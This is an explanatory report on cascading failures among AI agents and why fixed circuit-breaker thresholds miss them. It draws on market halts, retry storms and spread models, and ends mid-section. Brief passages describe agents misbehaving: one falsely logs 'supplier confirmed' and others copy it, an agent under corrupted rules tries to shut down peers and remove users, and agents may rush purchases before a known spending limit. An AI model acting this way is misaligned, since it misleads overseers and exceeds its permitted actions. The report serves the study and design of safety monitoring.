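# Cascading failures among AI agents and the limits of fixed circuit-breaker thresholds

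## What a cascade among AI agents is and what a circuit breaker does

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools, keeping a memory and exchanging messages. A tool is any program the model can call, such as a search engine, a database or a purchasing system. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that use one another's outputs as inputs. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a financial report. One agent delegates the work, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the revenue figures, a fourth runs a trend analysis in code, and the first then writes the summary. A system's topology is the pattern in which outputs pass between agents. It is a chain if each agent passes its work to the next, a star if everything goes through one central agent, and a mesh if the agents write to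 one another freely.

A cascade is a fault that spreads from one agent or tool to others, along the same routes as their work, and does more harm than if it had stayed where it began. Xing and Lin (2025) point out in *Looking Forward* that engineers have long studied such failures in power grids, where one component malfunctions and the components that depend on it change their behaviour. A common safeguard is the circuit breaker, a rule that halts or restricts activity when a measured signal crosses a threshold. Stock exchanges and web services use them. Somebody usually chooses the threshold in advance, with certain failures in mind, and doesn't change it while the system runs. It is much less clear how well a fixed threshold protects against a cascade that nobody anticipated.

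### A wrong date among four agents

A hypothetical company makes garden pumps and uses four AI agents to keep its assembly line supplied. A planner reads the suppliers' emails and writes a plan. A scheduling worker sets the line's timetable, a purchasing worker buys whatever is missing, and a reviewer checks their work before it takes effect.

A supplier writes that 2,000 motors will arrive on "05/06", meaning 6 May. The planner reads this as 5 June and puts that date in the plan. The scheduling worker finds that the line will have no motors for 30 days. The purchasing worker sees the gap and drafts an order for 2,000 motors from a second supplier, at 19 euros each. The reviewer checks the timetable and the order against the plan. Both match because both are based on it, so the reviewer approves. The purchasing worker sends the order, and the company spends an extra 38,000 euros on a duplicate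 set of motors.

If the date had stayed in the planner's notes, the harm would have been one wrong line in a document. A reviewer with access to the original email might have caught the error, but merely having a reviewer is weak protection. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes tests in which a planted error reached every agent in five of six multi-agent frameworks, including set-ups with an explicit reviewing role.

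A cascade's shape is its path, speed, channel and visible signs. Here the path runs from the planner through both workers and the reviewer to an outside supplier, and the cascade takes a few minutes. The channel is a shared plan, and there are no visible signs. A cascade is novel if the designers did not consider its shape when they set the safeguards. The wrong date is an ordinary clerical error, but it starts a novel cascade for a company whose engineers prepared only for crashed servers.

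Cascading failures are entry ASI08 in the most widely used list of agent risks, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. OWASP, an open community that publishes guidance on software security, released the list in December 2025 with input from more than 100 contributors (OWASP, 2025). *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by the list's co-lead, defines a cascading failure as a single fault or malicious event that spreads across linked agents while their chained actions amplify the harm.

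An event counts as ASI08 if a fault spreads, whatever the first fault was. Snyk's training lesson *Cascading Failures* explains that a cascade can start with a decision the model made up, bad data in an agent's memory or a tool's reply, or an attacker's prompt. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, applies the same rule and assigns ASI08 when a fault propagates beyond its origin "across agents, sessions, workflows, or a fleet". One record can carry several codes, so a poisoned memory that misleads other agents can count as both memory poisoning and ASI08. Defining the category by spread is sensible because a breaker is meant to stop the spread, but an engineer can't tell from the label what to measure.

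### What spreads

The most familiar failure to spread among agents is a service fault. When a tool stops responding, the agents that need it wait and call again, and the repeated calls use up connections and memory that other parts of the system need. In one scenario from OWASP, a compromised customer-service agent passes corrupted data to loan and fraud-detection agents. Their validation fails, but they mistake the errors for temporary ones and retry. The retries overwhelm the core systems and let fraudulent transactions past the safeguards. Service faults produce errors, delays and traffic, which are easy to count.

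The wrong date is false content that looks normal, and it makes no such noise. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "cascading reliability failures" for cases in which an agent accepts a colleague's wrong output as valid input and the error moves on silently, often with broader consequences at each step. The framework names three conditions that make this likelier, and the pump company meets all of them:

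- The agents hand over their work in ordinary language, in which "5 June" is as well formed as "6 May".
- They run on the same model, so the reviewer is prone to misread the date in the same way as the planner.
- They lose sight of the overall objective. Nobody asks whether the company needs a second batch of motors; each agent asks only whether its own piece fits the plan.

An error also "gains authority each time an agent relays it", according to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026). When the date leaves the planner, it is one agent's reading of an email. By the time it reaches the reviewer, it appears in a plan, a timetable and a purchase order, which look like three pieces of evidence but all rest on that one reading. OWASP calls this hallucination propagation and expects current detection and containment methods to fall short when it affects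 real-time decisions in vehicles, medicine or infrastructure.

Agents can also copy bad conduct. Suppose the purchasing worker writes "supplier confirmed" in the log without having contacted anybody, and the reviewer lets it pass. The scheduling worker reads the same log and starts doing the same. The practice can spread even if no particular false claim does. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey of the weaknesses of one family of agent software, reports a similar case in which outsiders could edit the document that held an agent's rules. The corrupted document led the agent to attempt to shut down other agents, remove users and pass the compromised policies on to its peers. That agent handed bad rules to others rather than being imitated by them, but in both cases several agents misbehave because one did.

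Cascades can change from one kind into another. The retry scenario begins as corrupted data and only later becomes a flood of failed calls, so a counter of failed calls would not detect it until the calls began to fail. OWASP also lists harmful collaboration, a case with no initial fault. Many agents each follow safe and valid instructions, but their combined actions are destructive, so a search for a broken agent would find none.

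### The software breaker, step by step

Programmers borrowed the circuit breaker from household wiring. The explainer *Circuit Breaker* (2014) credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It* with popularizing the idea. The breaker is a small piece of code between a program and the service it calls. It has three states, whose names follow electrical usage, so "closed" means that traffic flows.

Suppose the purchasing worker calls a supplier's stock service once a second through a breaker that opens after 5 failures in the last 20 calls and tests the service again 30 seconds later.

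1. **Closed.** Every call goes through, and the breaker records whether it succeeded. Then the stock service crashes. Five seconds later the record holds five failures, and the breaker opens.
2. **Open.** For 30 seconds every call returns an error at once, without reaching the service. About 30 calls that would have landed on a struggling server never arrive, and the worker does not sit waiting for answers.
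3. **Half-open.** The breaker lets one trial call through. If it fails, the breaker opens for another 30 seconds. If it succeeds, the breaker closes and clears its record.

Circuit breakers vary in how they count failures and successes, and the choice matters even for the faults they were built for. The version in Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* admits a limited number of trial calls and closes only after a set number of successes in a row, because a recovering service can fail again under a sudden flood of work. The simpler sample code in *Circuit Breaker* opens after five failures and resets the count to zero at every success. A service that repeatedly fails four times and then succeeds once would therefore fail 80% of its calls without ever opening the breaker. The article also suggests a failure rate, such as 50%, as a more sophisticated trigger, and separate limits for different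 errors, such as 10 for timeouts and 3 for failed connections.

Every breaker, in software or elsewhere, has a signal, a threshold, an action and a reset. For the stock service, the signal is the number of failures in the last 20 calls and the threshold is 5. The action is to refuse further calls, and the reset is a successful trial after 30 seconds. A designer has to get all four right for a given cascade, and any of them can fail in a novel one.

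### How a novel cascade gets past each part

Suppose the pump company puts this breaker on every tool its agents use, and the wrong date takes 20 calls to get from the email to the finished order. The planner opens the email and saves the plan, the workers read the plan, the stock service answers, and the second supplier's system accepts the order. All 20 calls succeed, so the signal stays at 0. Because the cascade doesn't change the signal, no threshold can detect it. Lowering the threshold from 5 to 1 wouldn't help, and neither would an adaptive threshold, which the system recomputes from its own recent behaviour.

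The company could pick a signal that the cascade does affect, such as the total value of a day's orders. Ordinary days stay under 40,000 euros, so the engineers set the limit at 50,000 to catch runaway spending. The duplicate is a single plausible order, and on a quiet day with 5,000 euros of other orders, it brings the total to only 43,000 and goes through. A limit of 30,000 would have caught it, but would also have stopped purchasing on many days when nothing was wrong.

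Now suppose some alarm does go off a minute after the planner saves the plan, and the breaker's action is to stop the planner. Both workers already have the date, and they carry on. If the action is to block the purchasing system instead, the purchasing worker may still have an email account, and can place the order by writing to the supplier. An action that cuts one route is enough only if the cascade has one route. (A cap on what the worker may spend, if it applied to every route, would limit the damage whether or not any alarm went off. Limits of this sort are called behaviour bounds, and they are a different safeguard from a breaker.)

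To determine whether it can reset, the breaker sends the purchasing system a trial call thirty seconds after blocking it. The call succeeds because the purchasing system was never broken. The breaker closes, the date in the plan is still 5 June, and the order goes out half a minute late. As Microsoft describes the pattern, a breaker treats the fault as gone once its trial calls succeed. This is reasonable for a crashed server but wrong for a fault in a document or an agent's memory.

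The same difficulty affects a more general argument for breakers. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends them for accidental incidents, on the grounds that these consist of "dynamics that cease when systemic coupling is broken", and recommends escalating countermeasures against an AI system that works against its overseers. The argument fits a storm of retries, which dies down once the calls stop. The wrong date is also accidental, but the error would survive the break and the failure would resume afterwards. The paper covers catastrophes on a national or global scale, and its framework does require responders to eliminate the threat before they relax the containment, a step that a 30-second timer skips.

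### Tiered breakers for an economy of agents

The circuit breaker that Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in December 2025 is more ambitious than the software kind, and improves on it mainly in the action and the reset. They think that general intelligence may first appear in a large network of specialised agents that trade skills, before any single system has it. They want this trade to take place inside controlled markets, and circuit breakers are one of ten mechanisms they propose for designing such markets.

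The circuit breaker responds to indicators of systemic risk and volatility, such as a rapid rise in the frequency of transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an abnormal share of resources, or the rate at which the network generates new tools. Its tiered responses range from automatically raising transaction costs or limiting call rates for particular fast-moving agents or sub-markets to pausing all non-essential agent activity. A mild first response is attractive because triggering it by mistake does little harm, so designers can set its threshold low.

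A halt automatically sends the anomaly for analysis, and full operation returns only after a person or system has classified it and, if necessary, contained it, not merely when a timer runs out. Tomašev and colleagues also ask for a reliable record of every sub-process that an agent has started or delegated, so that an overseer can interrupt those too, and for safe ways to restart when an interruption proves unwarranted. These measures would help the pump company a good deal, because stopping the planner would also stop the workers, and the order would wait until an analyst had looked at the plan.

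All of this depends on the breaker tripping, but the proposal gives no threshold values and reports no trials. The signals it lists measure how much agents do, how fast, and how concentrated their resources are. These would clearly show a retry storm, but not four agents exchanging a dozen messages about one order with the wrong date, because their activity is otherwise normal. The proposal does describe a limit to thresholds in a related context. If general intelligence emerges gradually in a network, it says, there may be no distinct moment to detect, and overseers may need to watch trends as well. A slow cascade poses much the same problem, because each day's figures differ only a little from those of the day before.

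### What it means to cover a cascade

A breaker covers a cascade if its halt comes in time and stops the spread, and if it doesn't trip without cause so often that its operators switch it off. If the purchasing worker sends the order in the fourth minute, a halt in the fifth is too late, even if the diagnosis is accurate. A halt in the third minute also fails to cover the cascade if it leaves the email route open, because the cascade can still spread that way.

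The requirement to avoid false trips, which are halts when there was no cascade, is easy to overlook. How often they happen depends heavily on the system's normal failure rate. Suppose the earlier rule of 5 failures in 20 calls applies and failures are independent. If a healthy service fails 2% of its calls, the chance of at least 5 failures in 20 calls is about 1 in 26,000. If it fails 10%, which is believable for an agent that scrapes untidy websites, the chance is about 1 in 23. At one call a second, the breaker on the 10% service would trip every few minutes without a cascade. Both *Circuit Breaker* and Microsoft advise giving staff a manual way to reset a breaker, and staff would probably get used to resetting this one without investigating.

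False trips can also cause damage. Sotiropoulos describes a group of cyber-defence agents in which one mistakes harmless traffic for a coordinated attack. The others accept the alert as authoritative and follow their automated playbooks, causing an outage by shutting down services and isolating networks.

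## The record of fixed circuit breakers in stock markets and software services

American stock exchanges have used circuit breakers with fixed thresholds since 1988, and large web services have published accounts of their outages for more than a decade. Together these provide the longest public record of how fixed thresholds perform in failures that nobody planned for. However, there was no parallel market without a breaker for comparison, so the record is more useful for explaining why a breaker did not trip than for proving that a halt helped.

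### Trigger levels for the whole American market

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6%. A year later the exchanges adopted a rule that stopped all share trading for an hour if the index fell 250 points below the previous day's close, and for two hours if it fell 400. The exchanges have changed the levels three times since then, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which exchanges and trading firms wrote.

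| Year | Triggers, as a fall from the previous close | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 and 400 points (12% and 19%) | The crash of 1987 |
| 1997 | 350 and 550 points (5.4% and 8.5%) | The index had roughly tripled |
| 1998 | 10%, 20% and 30% | The halts of October 1997 |
| 2012 | 7%, 13% and 20%, now of the broader S&P 500 index | The flash crash of May 2010 |

The breaker tripped for the first time on 27 October 1997, and it was probably a false trip. The threshold had stayed at 350 points since January while the index rose, so by then it represented a fall of only 4.5%. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, noted that the index had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945, and they found little evidence that the market was running out of buyers. Trading resumed after half an hour, the index dropped another 200 points in 24 minutes,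 and the second trigger closed the market for the day. The problem was that the threshold was set in points, and a switch to percentages fixed it.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, amid worry about Greek debt, the Dow was down 3.9% at 2:42 p.m. Five minutes later it was down 9.16%, and a minute and a half after that it had regained nearly all of that five-minute loss. Schapiro (2010), then chair of the SEC, gave these figures to a Senate subcommittee in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*.

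The market-wide breaker did not trip because the market fell by less than 10%, the first trigger. A 10% fall would not have tripped it either, because the fall came after 2:30 p.m., when the 1998 rules no longer allowed a halt at that level. A lower threshold and a later cut-off would have fixed both problems, and the exchanges adopted both in 2012.

The signal was harder to fix because an index is an average, and much of the damage was in individual securities. Procter & Gamble fell about 36%. One stock that had opened above $40 traded for a cent. More than a quarter of exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which are baskets of shares or bonds that trade like a single share, briefly lost over half their price. The exchanges later cancelled trades in 326 securities.

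Another fixed breaker did trip that afternoon. The CME Group, which runs the main market for futures on the S&P 500, automatically pauses trading when orders would push the price too far too fast. After futures fell 12.75 points in about half a second, it paused trading for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, drawing on the official investigation, reports that futures prices then steadied and began to recover. But at about the same time buyers were disappearing from the market for ordinary shares, and the Dow did not reach its low until two minutes later. The pause seems to have worked in the futures market, but it did not cover the share market, where the cascade had already spread.

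Regulators responded with breakers for single shares. The SEC's *New Stock-by-Stock Circuit Breakers* dates the first rules to 10 June 2010, five weeks after the crash, and their extension to September of that year. At first, trading in an S&P 500 share paused for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. Price bands, which regulators approved in 2012, later replaced these pauses. Exchanges may not trade a share outside a band around its average price over the last five minutes. Trading pauses if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. The ban on trades outside the band is a behaviour bound, because it applies whether or not anything is wrong. The trigger for the pause is partly adaptive, because the band moves with recent prices.

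### 24 August 2015: more than a thousand halts in a day

An unfamiliar cascade set off the new bands on 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares. The S&P 500 fell about 5% at the opening, not enough to trigger the market-wide breaker, but the bands halted trading 1,278 times in 471 securities, most of them ETFs.

The price of an ETF normally follows the shares it holds, because dealers trade one against the other when their prices diverge. That morning, many of the shares had not opened or were also paused. Dealers could not work out what the funds were worth and stayed out of the market, so funds reopened at poor prices, hit their price bands and paused again.

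In each security, the signal and threshold worked as intended. But the action halted securities one at a time although their prices depended on one another, and the reset reopened a fund even if nobody could price it. Some exchanges have since changed the reset to extend a reopening auction if the price would otherwise land too far from a reference value. The MWCB Working Group found that in March 2020, ETFs under this rule were less likely to pause again soon after reopening than ETFs on Nasdaq, which had not yet adopted it. The exchanges list different funds, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

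### China's breaker and the magnet effect

China's market-wide breaker lasted four trading days. It halted trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large mainland companies, moved 5%, and closed the market for the day if the index moved 7%. The index reached both thresholds on the breaker's first day, 4 January 2016. On 7 January it fell 5% within 15 minutes of the opening, and the fall reached 7% almost as soon as trading resumed. The regulator suspended the rule that evening and blamed a magnet effect.

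The magnet effect is a rush to trade before an expected halt. Someone who wants to sell today and sees the index down 4% may sell at once for fear of being locked in when trading halts at 5%. If enough people do this, their selling causes the halt. In 2016, the Chinese case worried an American advisory committee enough that it suggested raising the first US trigger from 7% to around 10%.

After the halts of 1997, many in the American industry thought that the triggers had been too close together, and that the threat of closure for the day had added to the selling once trading resumed. China repeated this design, with triggers at 5% and 7%, the second of which closed the market for the day. But Chinese shares had other reasons to fall that week, including weak factory figures and a falling currency. A steep fall would take the index past both triggers even if nobody were rushing to sell before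 the market closed, and two days of trading are too few to show whether the design added to the selling.

The best evidence against a magnet effect comes from March 2020, when the S&P 500 fell 7% and trading halted on four days as the pandemic spread. Each time, the index fell further after the halt, to lows between 8.0% and 12.2%, but never reached the second trigger at 13%. On a fifth day it fell 6.07% and recovered without a halt. The MWCB Working Group concluded that neither the 7% nor the 13% trigger attracts prices. That conclusion is reasonable, but the test was weak because three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after a single second, which left traders hardly any time to rush. The group also drew no conclusion about the 20% trigger, which most resembles the Chinese rule because it closes the market for the day. A closure gives traders much more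 reason to hurry than a short halt with the next trigger six points away.

All four parts of the breaker worked in March 2020. The exchanges halted more than 9,000 securities on time, and every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. However, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2021), in which the New York Stock Exchange asked to make the 2012 levels permanent, CME staff halted futures by hand after a conference call, about a minute late, and options exchanges had to nullify about 5,000 trades. *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, a press release from the World Federation of Exchanges, reports that returns stabilised after the halts. The federation represents exchanges, and its study could not observe how returns would have moved on the same days without a halt. March 2020 was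 also the kind of cascade the breaker had been built for, a fall in nearly every share at once.

### Retry storms and metastable failures

The best-documented cascade in software is the retry storm, in which callers keep a slow service slow by resending requests. Suppose a service can answer 100 requests a second, in the order they arrive, and callers send 80 new ones a second. A caller who gets no answer within two seconds resends the request, up to three times.

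If demand jumps to 150 calls a second for three seconds, 150 calls queue up. The last of them waits 1.5 seconds, no caller times out, and the queue clears in about eight seconds.

If the same surge lasts ten seconds, it has a very different result:

1. After four seconds 200 calls are waiting, so every new call will take more than two seconds.
2. From the sixth second callers give up and resend, and the queue grows much faster. It holds about 1,400 calls when the surge ends.
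3. Customers go back to 80 requests a second, but each request now times out and goes out four times. The service soon receives 320 calls a second and can answer 100.

The service is running at full capacity, but all its answers go to callers who have stopped waiting for them. The surge is over, yet the queue still grows by 220 calls a second. To recover, an operator has to discard the queue or limit customers to fewer than 25 requests a second (25 × 4 = 100), even though the service could comfortably handle 80 a second before the surge.

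Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, gave the name "metastable failure" to cases like this, in which a system stays in a bad state after the cause has gone. (Brooker (2021) objected that the idea was less new than they suggested, because control engineers and operations researchers already knew it well.)

The software circuit breaker works well against this cascade. It counts timeouts as failures, so the callers' breakers open. If they open as the surge ends, the service clears its 1,400 waiting calls in 14 seconds, so the trial call made after 30 seconds succeeds.

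Even so, such failures cause some of the worst outages. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) identified 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations from hundreds of public incident reports. These include at least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) over a decade. The failures most often lasted 4 to 10 hours, and retries sustained more than half of them. Engineers recovered from more than half by turning work away. The sample is little help in estimating how often breakers succeed, because companies seldom publish reports on outages they avoided.

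In an experiment in the same paper, Huang and colleagues ran a database at about 6,200 requests a second and cut its main server's processing power for ten seconds. The database recovered from a 78% cut. After an 80% cut, it was still failing when the run ended several minutes later, with only 600 of about 20,000 attempts a second succeeding. It recovered from the 80% cut if the cut lasted nine seconds or if the load was 30% lower. A threshold on lost processing power would therefore have to change with the load and the length of the disturbance.

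Some metastable failures involve no overload at all. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers kept rising and falling because each component's attempts to stabilise itself unsettled the others. A breaker that counts errors and delays measures the wrong thing for this kind of failure. The paper also simulates an ordinary retry storm and argues that the real remedy is to change the order of work. If the server handles new requests before retries, or callers wait longer after each failed attempt, the storm does not sustain itself and no breaker has to trip.

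### Limits that adjust themselves

A well-chosen fixed limit can prevent a retry storm. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) simulated a server that handles 10 requests a second for clients that send 5 a second, wait five seconds and retry up to five times. They then raised the load to 15 a second for ten minutes. After the surge, the server stayed in collapse when its queue could hold 150 requests but recovered when the queue could hold only 35. This is probably because 35 requests take 3.5 seconds to clear, which is within the clients' five-second wait, while 150 take 15 seconds. But if a failing disk halves the server's speed, 35 requests take seven seconds to clear, so clients can start retrying even with the lower limit.

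An adaptive concurrency limit deals with this by capping the number of requests in progress and recomputing the cap from measured response times. Netflix released a well-known version in 2018, modelled on the way internet connections adjust their sending rate. A typical rule is:

new limit = old limit × (normal response time ÷ current response time) + a small allowance

Suppose the limit is 40, the normal response time is 100 milliseconds and the allowance is 6. If requests start to queue and responses take 200 milliseconds, the limit falls to 40 × (100/200) + 6 = 26, and the service immediately refuses any requests above it. Once responses are back to 100 milliseconds, the limit rises by 6 at each update, to 32 and then 38, until delays reappear.

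For this to work, overload has to show up as delay, and refusing a request has to take much less work than answering it. Callers also have to wait after a refusal, or their retries will add to the load. The service needs an accurate baseline for normal delay. If it measures the baseline during a slow spell, it will treat 200 milliseconds as healthy and leave the queue in place. Some versions therefore periodically cut traffic to a few requests and measure again. Requests should also take roughly the same time. This is a problem for language models, which may need a second for one answer and several minutes for another, so a run of long tasks can look like overload.

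An adaptive limit improves the threshold but still relies on the signal its designers chose. It would not have helped with the gaming platform's oscillating servers unless the oscillation had shown up as delay.

### Whether the rules improved only after each failure

Operators mostly made changes after failures, but some of the changes in software made matters worse. After an AWS database failed in 2014, engineers concluded that its servers had given up too early and made them retry without limit, which can add to the load in a later failure. Spotify added detailed logging of failed requests after an outage in April 2013. In June, the extra logging made each retry take more work and helped to cause a second outage. Huang and colleagues, who describe both cases, blame a poor understanding of the feedback loop.

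In one good example of foresight, the exchanges prepared in 2019 to rehearse the morning after a 20% fall, although the 20% trigger had never tripped. They discovered that they had planned to reopen in different ways, and that one data system would have rejected some closing prices. They fixed both problems in March 2020. They didn't have to guess what might cause a 20% fall. Operators can rehearse the action and the reset without knowing how the next cascade will unfold, but they can't test a signal this way unless they have some cascade in mind.

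Metastable failures are hard to predict. In 2021, Bronson and colleagues called protection against unknown metastable failures an open problem. Four years later, Isaacs and colleagues could use a mathematical model to map, in seconds, the conditions that put simple services at risk. But the model covers only the queues and retries that an engineer has put into it, and they still described finding such weaknesses before a failure as an open problem.

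### What carries over to AI agents

Retry storms carry over to AI agents almost unchanged, because an agent's tool calls are ordinary network requests. Chains of agents can make the storms worse. If three agents in a row each try a failing step four times, one request at the top can become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 calls at the bottom. Circuit breakers, longer waits between retries and adaptive limits are all worth having against retry storms.

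False content has no equivalent of the S&P 500. The index gives everybody one number, updated every second, and a fall in it is a large part of the harm the breaker is meant to contain. The pump company had no such number for its wrong date. Even in markets, where every security has its own price to watch, much of the damage in May 2010 was not visible in an average.

Speed is less of an obstacle for automatic halts than for halts that depend on people. The futures exchange's automatic rule caught a fall that took half a second, and software can halt agents just as fast once it has a signal. In March 2020, people took about a minute to arrange a halt by conference call. The pump company's wrong order goes out in the fourth minute, so a person who has to notice the problem, understand it and stop the right agents may well be too late.

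A magnet effect is conceivable only among agents that know the threshold and gain something by acting before it is reached. For example, a purchasing agent that still has parts to buy might bring its purchases forward if it knows from its instructions that orders stop at 50,000 euros a day. The company can avoid this fairly easily by leaving the figure out of the instructions.

Shared models matter most when the breaker resets. A pause in a stock market gives buyers with a different opinion time to arrive. The pump company's agents share a model, so a 15-minute pause would probably not change their conclusion. New evidence, such as the supplier's original email, would be more likely to change it.

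## Mathematical models of spread and of the delay before a halt

Suppose the pump company could always see which of its agents relied on the wrong date, and had a breaker that tripped once a set number did. Whether the halt came in time would depend on how fast the error spread and how long the agents took to stop. Models borrowed from epidemiology show how the two combine, and why a threshold that works for one kind of spread can fail for another.

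### How an error passes from agent to agent

*From Spark to Fire* contains a model of this kind, with values fitted to real agents. It follows one false claim through a fixed group of agents, round by round. Each agent i has a number sᵢ, the probability that it relies on the claim, either by repeating it or by building on it. The average of these numbers is the error coverage, S(t). Two rates drive the model:

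- **Transmission, β**, is the chance that an agent relying on the claim passes it to a given reader in one round.
- **Recovery, δ**, is the chance that an agent relying on the claim drops it in one round, because it corrects itself, forgets the claim or meets an outside check.

The update from one round to the next is:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) × sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − Π(1 − β × sⱼ(t))]

The first term covers agents that already relied on the claim and have not dropped it, and the second covers new adoption. The product Π runs over every agent j whose output agent i reads, and gives the probability that all of them fail to pass the claim on. Suppose β is 0.37 and the reviewer reads two workers who both rely on the wrong date. Both fail to pass it on with probability 0.63 × 0.63 = 0.40, so the reviewer adopts the date with probability 0.60.

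To estimate β and δ, the researchers gave groups of five agents a random codeword and recorded which agents' output contained it over five rounds. They ran 20 trials for each topology. The fitted curves typically differed from the observed coverage by 3 to 7 percentage points. A meaningless codeword is easy to trace, but its spread shows only that agents copy text, not that they believe it. When the researchers fitted the same model to logs of real attack messages, the typical error was about 17 points.

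### The growth test and the spectral radius

While few agents hold the error, the expression in square brackets is close to β times the sum of the sⱼ. Each round is then nearly a multiplication, and in the long run coverage changes by a constant factor per round:

G = 1 − δ + β × ρ(A)

The matrix A has a 1 wherever agent i reads agent j and a 0 elsewhere. A small initial error grows if G is above 1, or equivalently if β × ρ(A) > δ.

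The quantity ρ(A) is the spectral radius of the table, and for small groups one can find it by hand. Give every agent the number 1. In each round, replace every agent's number with the sum of the numbers of the agents it reads. The spectral radius is the factor by which the numbers grow per round in the long run. With six agents:

- In a full mesh everyone reads five others, so the numbers go from 1 to 5 to 25, and ρ is 5.
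- In a two-way star the centre reads the five outer agents, and they read only the centre. The numbers grow fivefold every two rounds, so ρ is √5, or about 2.24.
- In a one-way chain the first agent reads nobody, so its number drops to 0. The second agent's number follows a round later, and after six rounds every number is 0. So ρ is 0.

| Topology | Fitted β | Fitted δ | Coverage in last round | ρ for the five agents tested | ρ for six agents |
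|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% | 0 | 0 |
| Two-way star | 0.67 | 0 | 100% | 2 | 2.24 |
| Full mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% | 4 | 5 |

The mesh has the lowest β but nearly complete coverage, because each agent hears the codeword from several others.

The test is standard. The textbook treatment in *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) gives the same condition for epidemics, and *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) uses a spectral radius to test the stability of agent systems. But a wide outbreak can happen below the boundary and isn't certain above it. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) simulated 32 agents using a related measure whose boundary is 1. A wide outbreak followed in about 20% of runs at a value of 1.2 and in about 5% at 0.64.

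### Why a chain passes the test and fills up anyway

For the one-way chain, β × ρ(A) is 0 and δ is 0.005, so the condition predicts no growth, but coverage reached 92%. The paper's appendix confirms that each agent read only the agent before it, so the value of 0 is correct.

The reason is that the error spreads to about one more agent each round. When the first of six agents in a chain starts with the error, the full update with the fitted β and δ raises coverage from 17% to 32%, 47%, 62%, 78% and 93% over five rounds. The error doesn't multiply because no route leads back to an agent that has already had its turn.

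The growth test is correct that the error dies out in the very long run. The first agent doesn't read any other agent's output, so it can't pick up the error again once it recovers, and it has a 0.5% chance of recovering each round. The other agents eventually recover too. But the first agent would need about 138 rounds to reach a 50% chance of having recovered, and the job ends after five.

*Structure and dynamical behaviour of non-normal networks* (2018) describes systems that pass the stability test but still strongly amplify small disturbances for a time. This amplification can occur only where some links run one way, as they do in most agent workflows. Li, Wang and Van Mieghem found in *Epidemic threshold in directed networks* (2013) that one-way links also lower the spectral radius. A workflow with many such links can therefore look safer on the test than it is over the length of a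 job. The condition given by Niu and colleagues carries the usual requirement that every agent be able to reach every other, which a one-way chain does not meet.

The fitted curve for the chain is weak evidence about the individual steps, though. The researchers started every agent in the model at the average coverage they had observed after the first round. The first agent in a chain can never gain coverage, so if every agent had started at 20% (one agent in five), the average could not have passed 84%. Because the curve passes 84%, the codeword must already have spread some way down the chain when the curve begins.

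The test can also overpredict spread. With the paper's message-checking defence switched on, β × ρ(A) still exceeded δ, but coverage ended between 4% and 18%. Spread did grow, but too slowly to matter within the run. *From Spark to Fire* calls the test a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

A finite sum suits short jobs better. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) add up an error's contributions along every path of one link, two links and so on, up to the longest path in the run, so they need no assumption about long-run stability. If each agent in a six-agent chain passes the error to the next with probability 0.92, the expected number of agents reached is 1 + 0.92 + 0.92² + … + 0.92⁵, or about 4.9 of the 6.

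Yu and colleagues measured the values that go into such sums. They ran the same task with and without an injected error, recorded how much each agent's input and output changed, and combined these responses along the workflow to predict how strongly the final output would change. Across three base models, the predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured changes, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression. The responses came from the kinds of error they had injected, so applying the method to an unfamiliar error means assuming that it spreads in a similar way.

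### How far an error gets before the halt

Suppose a breaker trips when coverage reaches a threshold θ, and the agents stop L rounds later. If coverage grows by the factor G in each of those rounds, it ends at about:

final coverage ≈ θ × G^L

The following figures are an illustration, not a measurement. Take 100 agents who each read five others, which gives the same spectral radius as the six-agent mesh, 5. The threshold is 10% and the halt takes two rounds. A slow cascade with G = 1.2 ends at 10% × 1.2² = 14%. With the β and δ fitted to the mesh, G is 1 − 0.025 + 0.37 × 5 = 2.825, and the cascade ends at 80%. (For the five agents in the actual mesh, G would be 2.455 and the result 60%.)

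The formula overestimates the spread when the error is this widespread, because many of the agents that receive it already have it. The full update gives 54% of the system for the fast cascade, even though the breaker tripped as designed.

The outcome can also be worse because the breaker measures coverage only once a round. For example, a fast cascade at 8% coverage doesn't trip the breaker. By the next reading, coverage has reached 21% and the breaker trips, but coverage rises to 78% before the agents stop.

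To keep the final figure under 20%, the company could set the threshold at 14% for the slow cascade but would need 2.5% for the fast one. It could also shorten the delay. Halting one round sooner lowers the final figure as much as dividing the threshold by G, so it helps most in the fastest cascades. A threshold that adapted to the measured growth could in principle handle both speeds, but growth is hard to measure that early, since 2.5% of 100 agents is only two or three agents and an increase from one to three may well be chance.

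The same two-round delay that makes the breaker ineffective in a mesh lets the error reach at most two more agents in a one-way chain of 100.

### One contact or several

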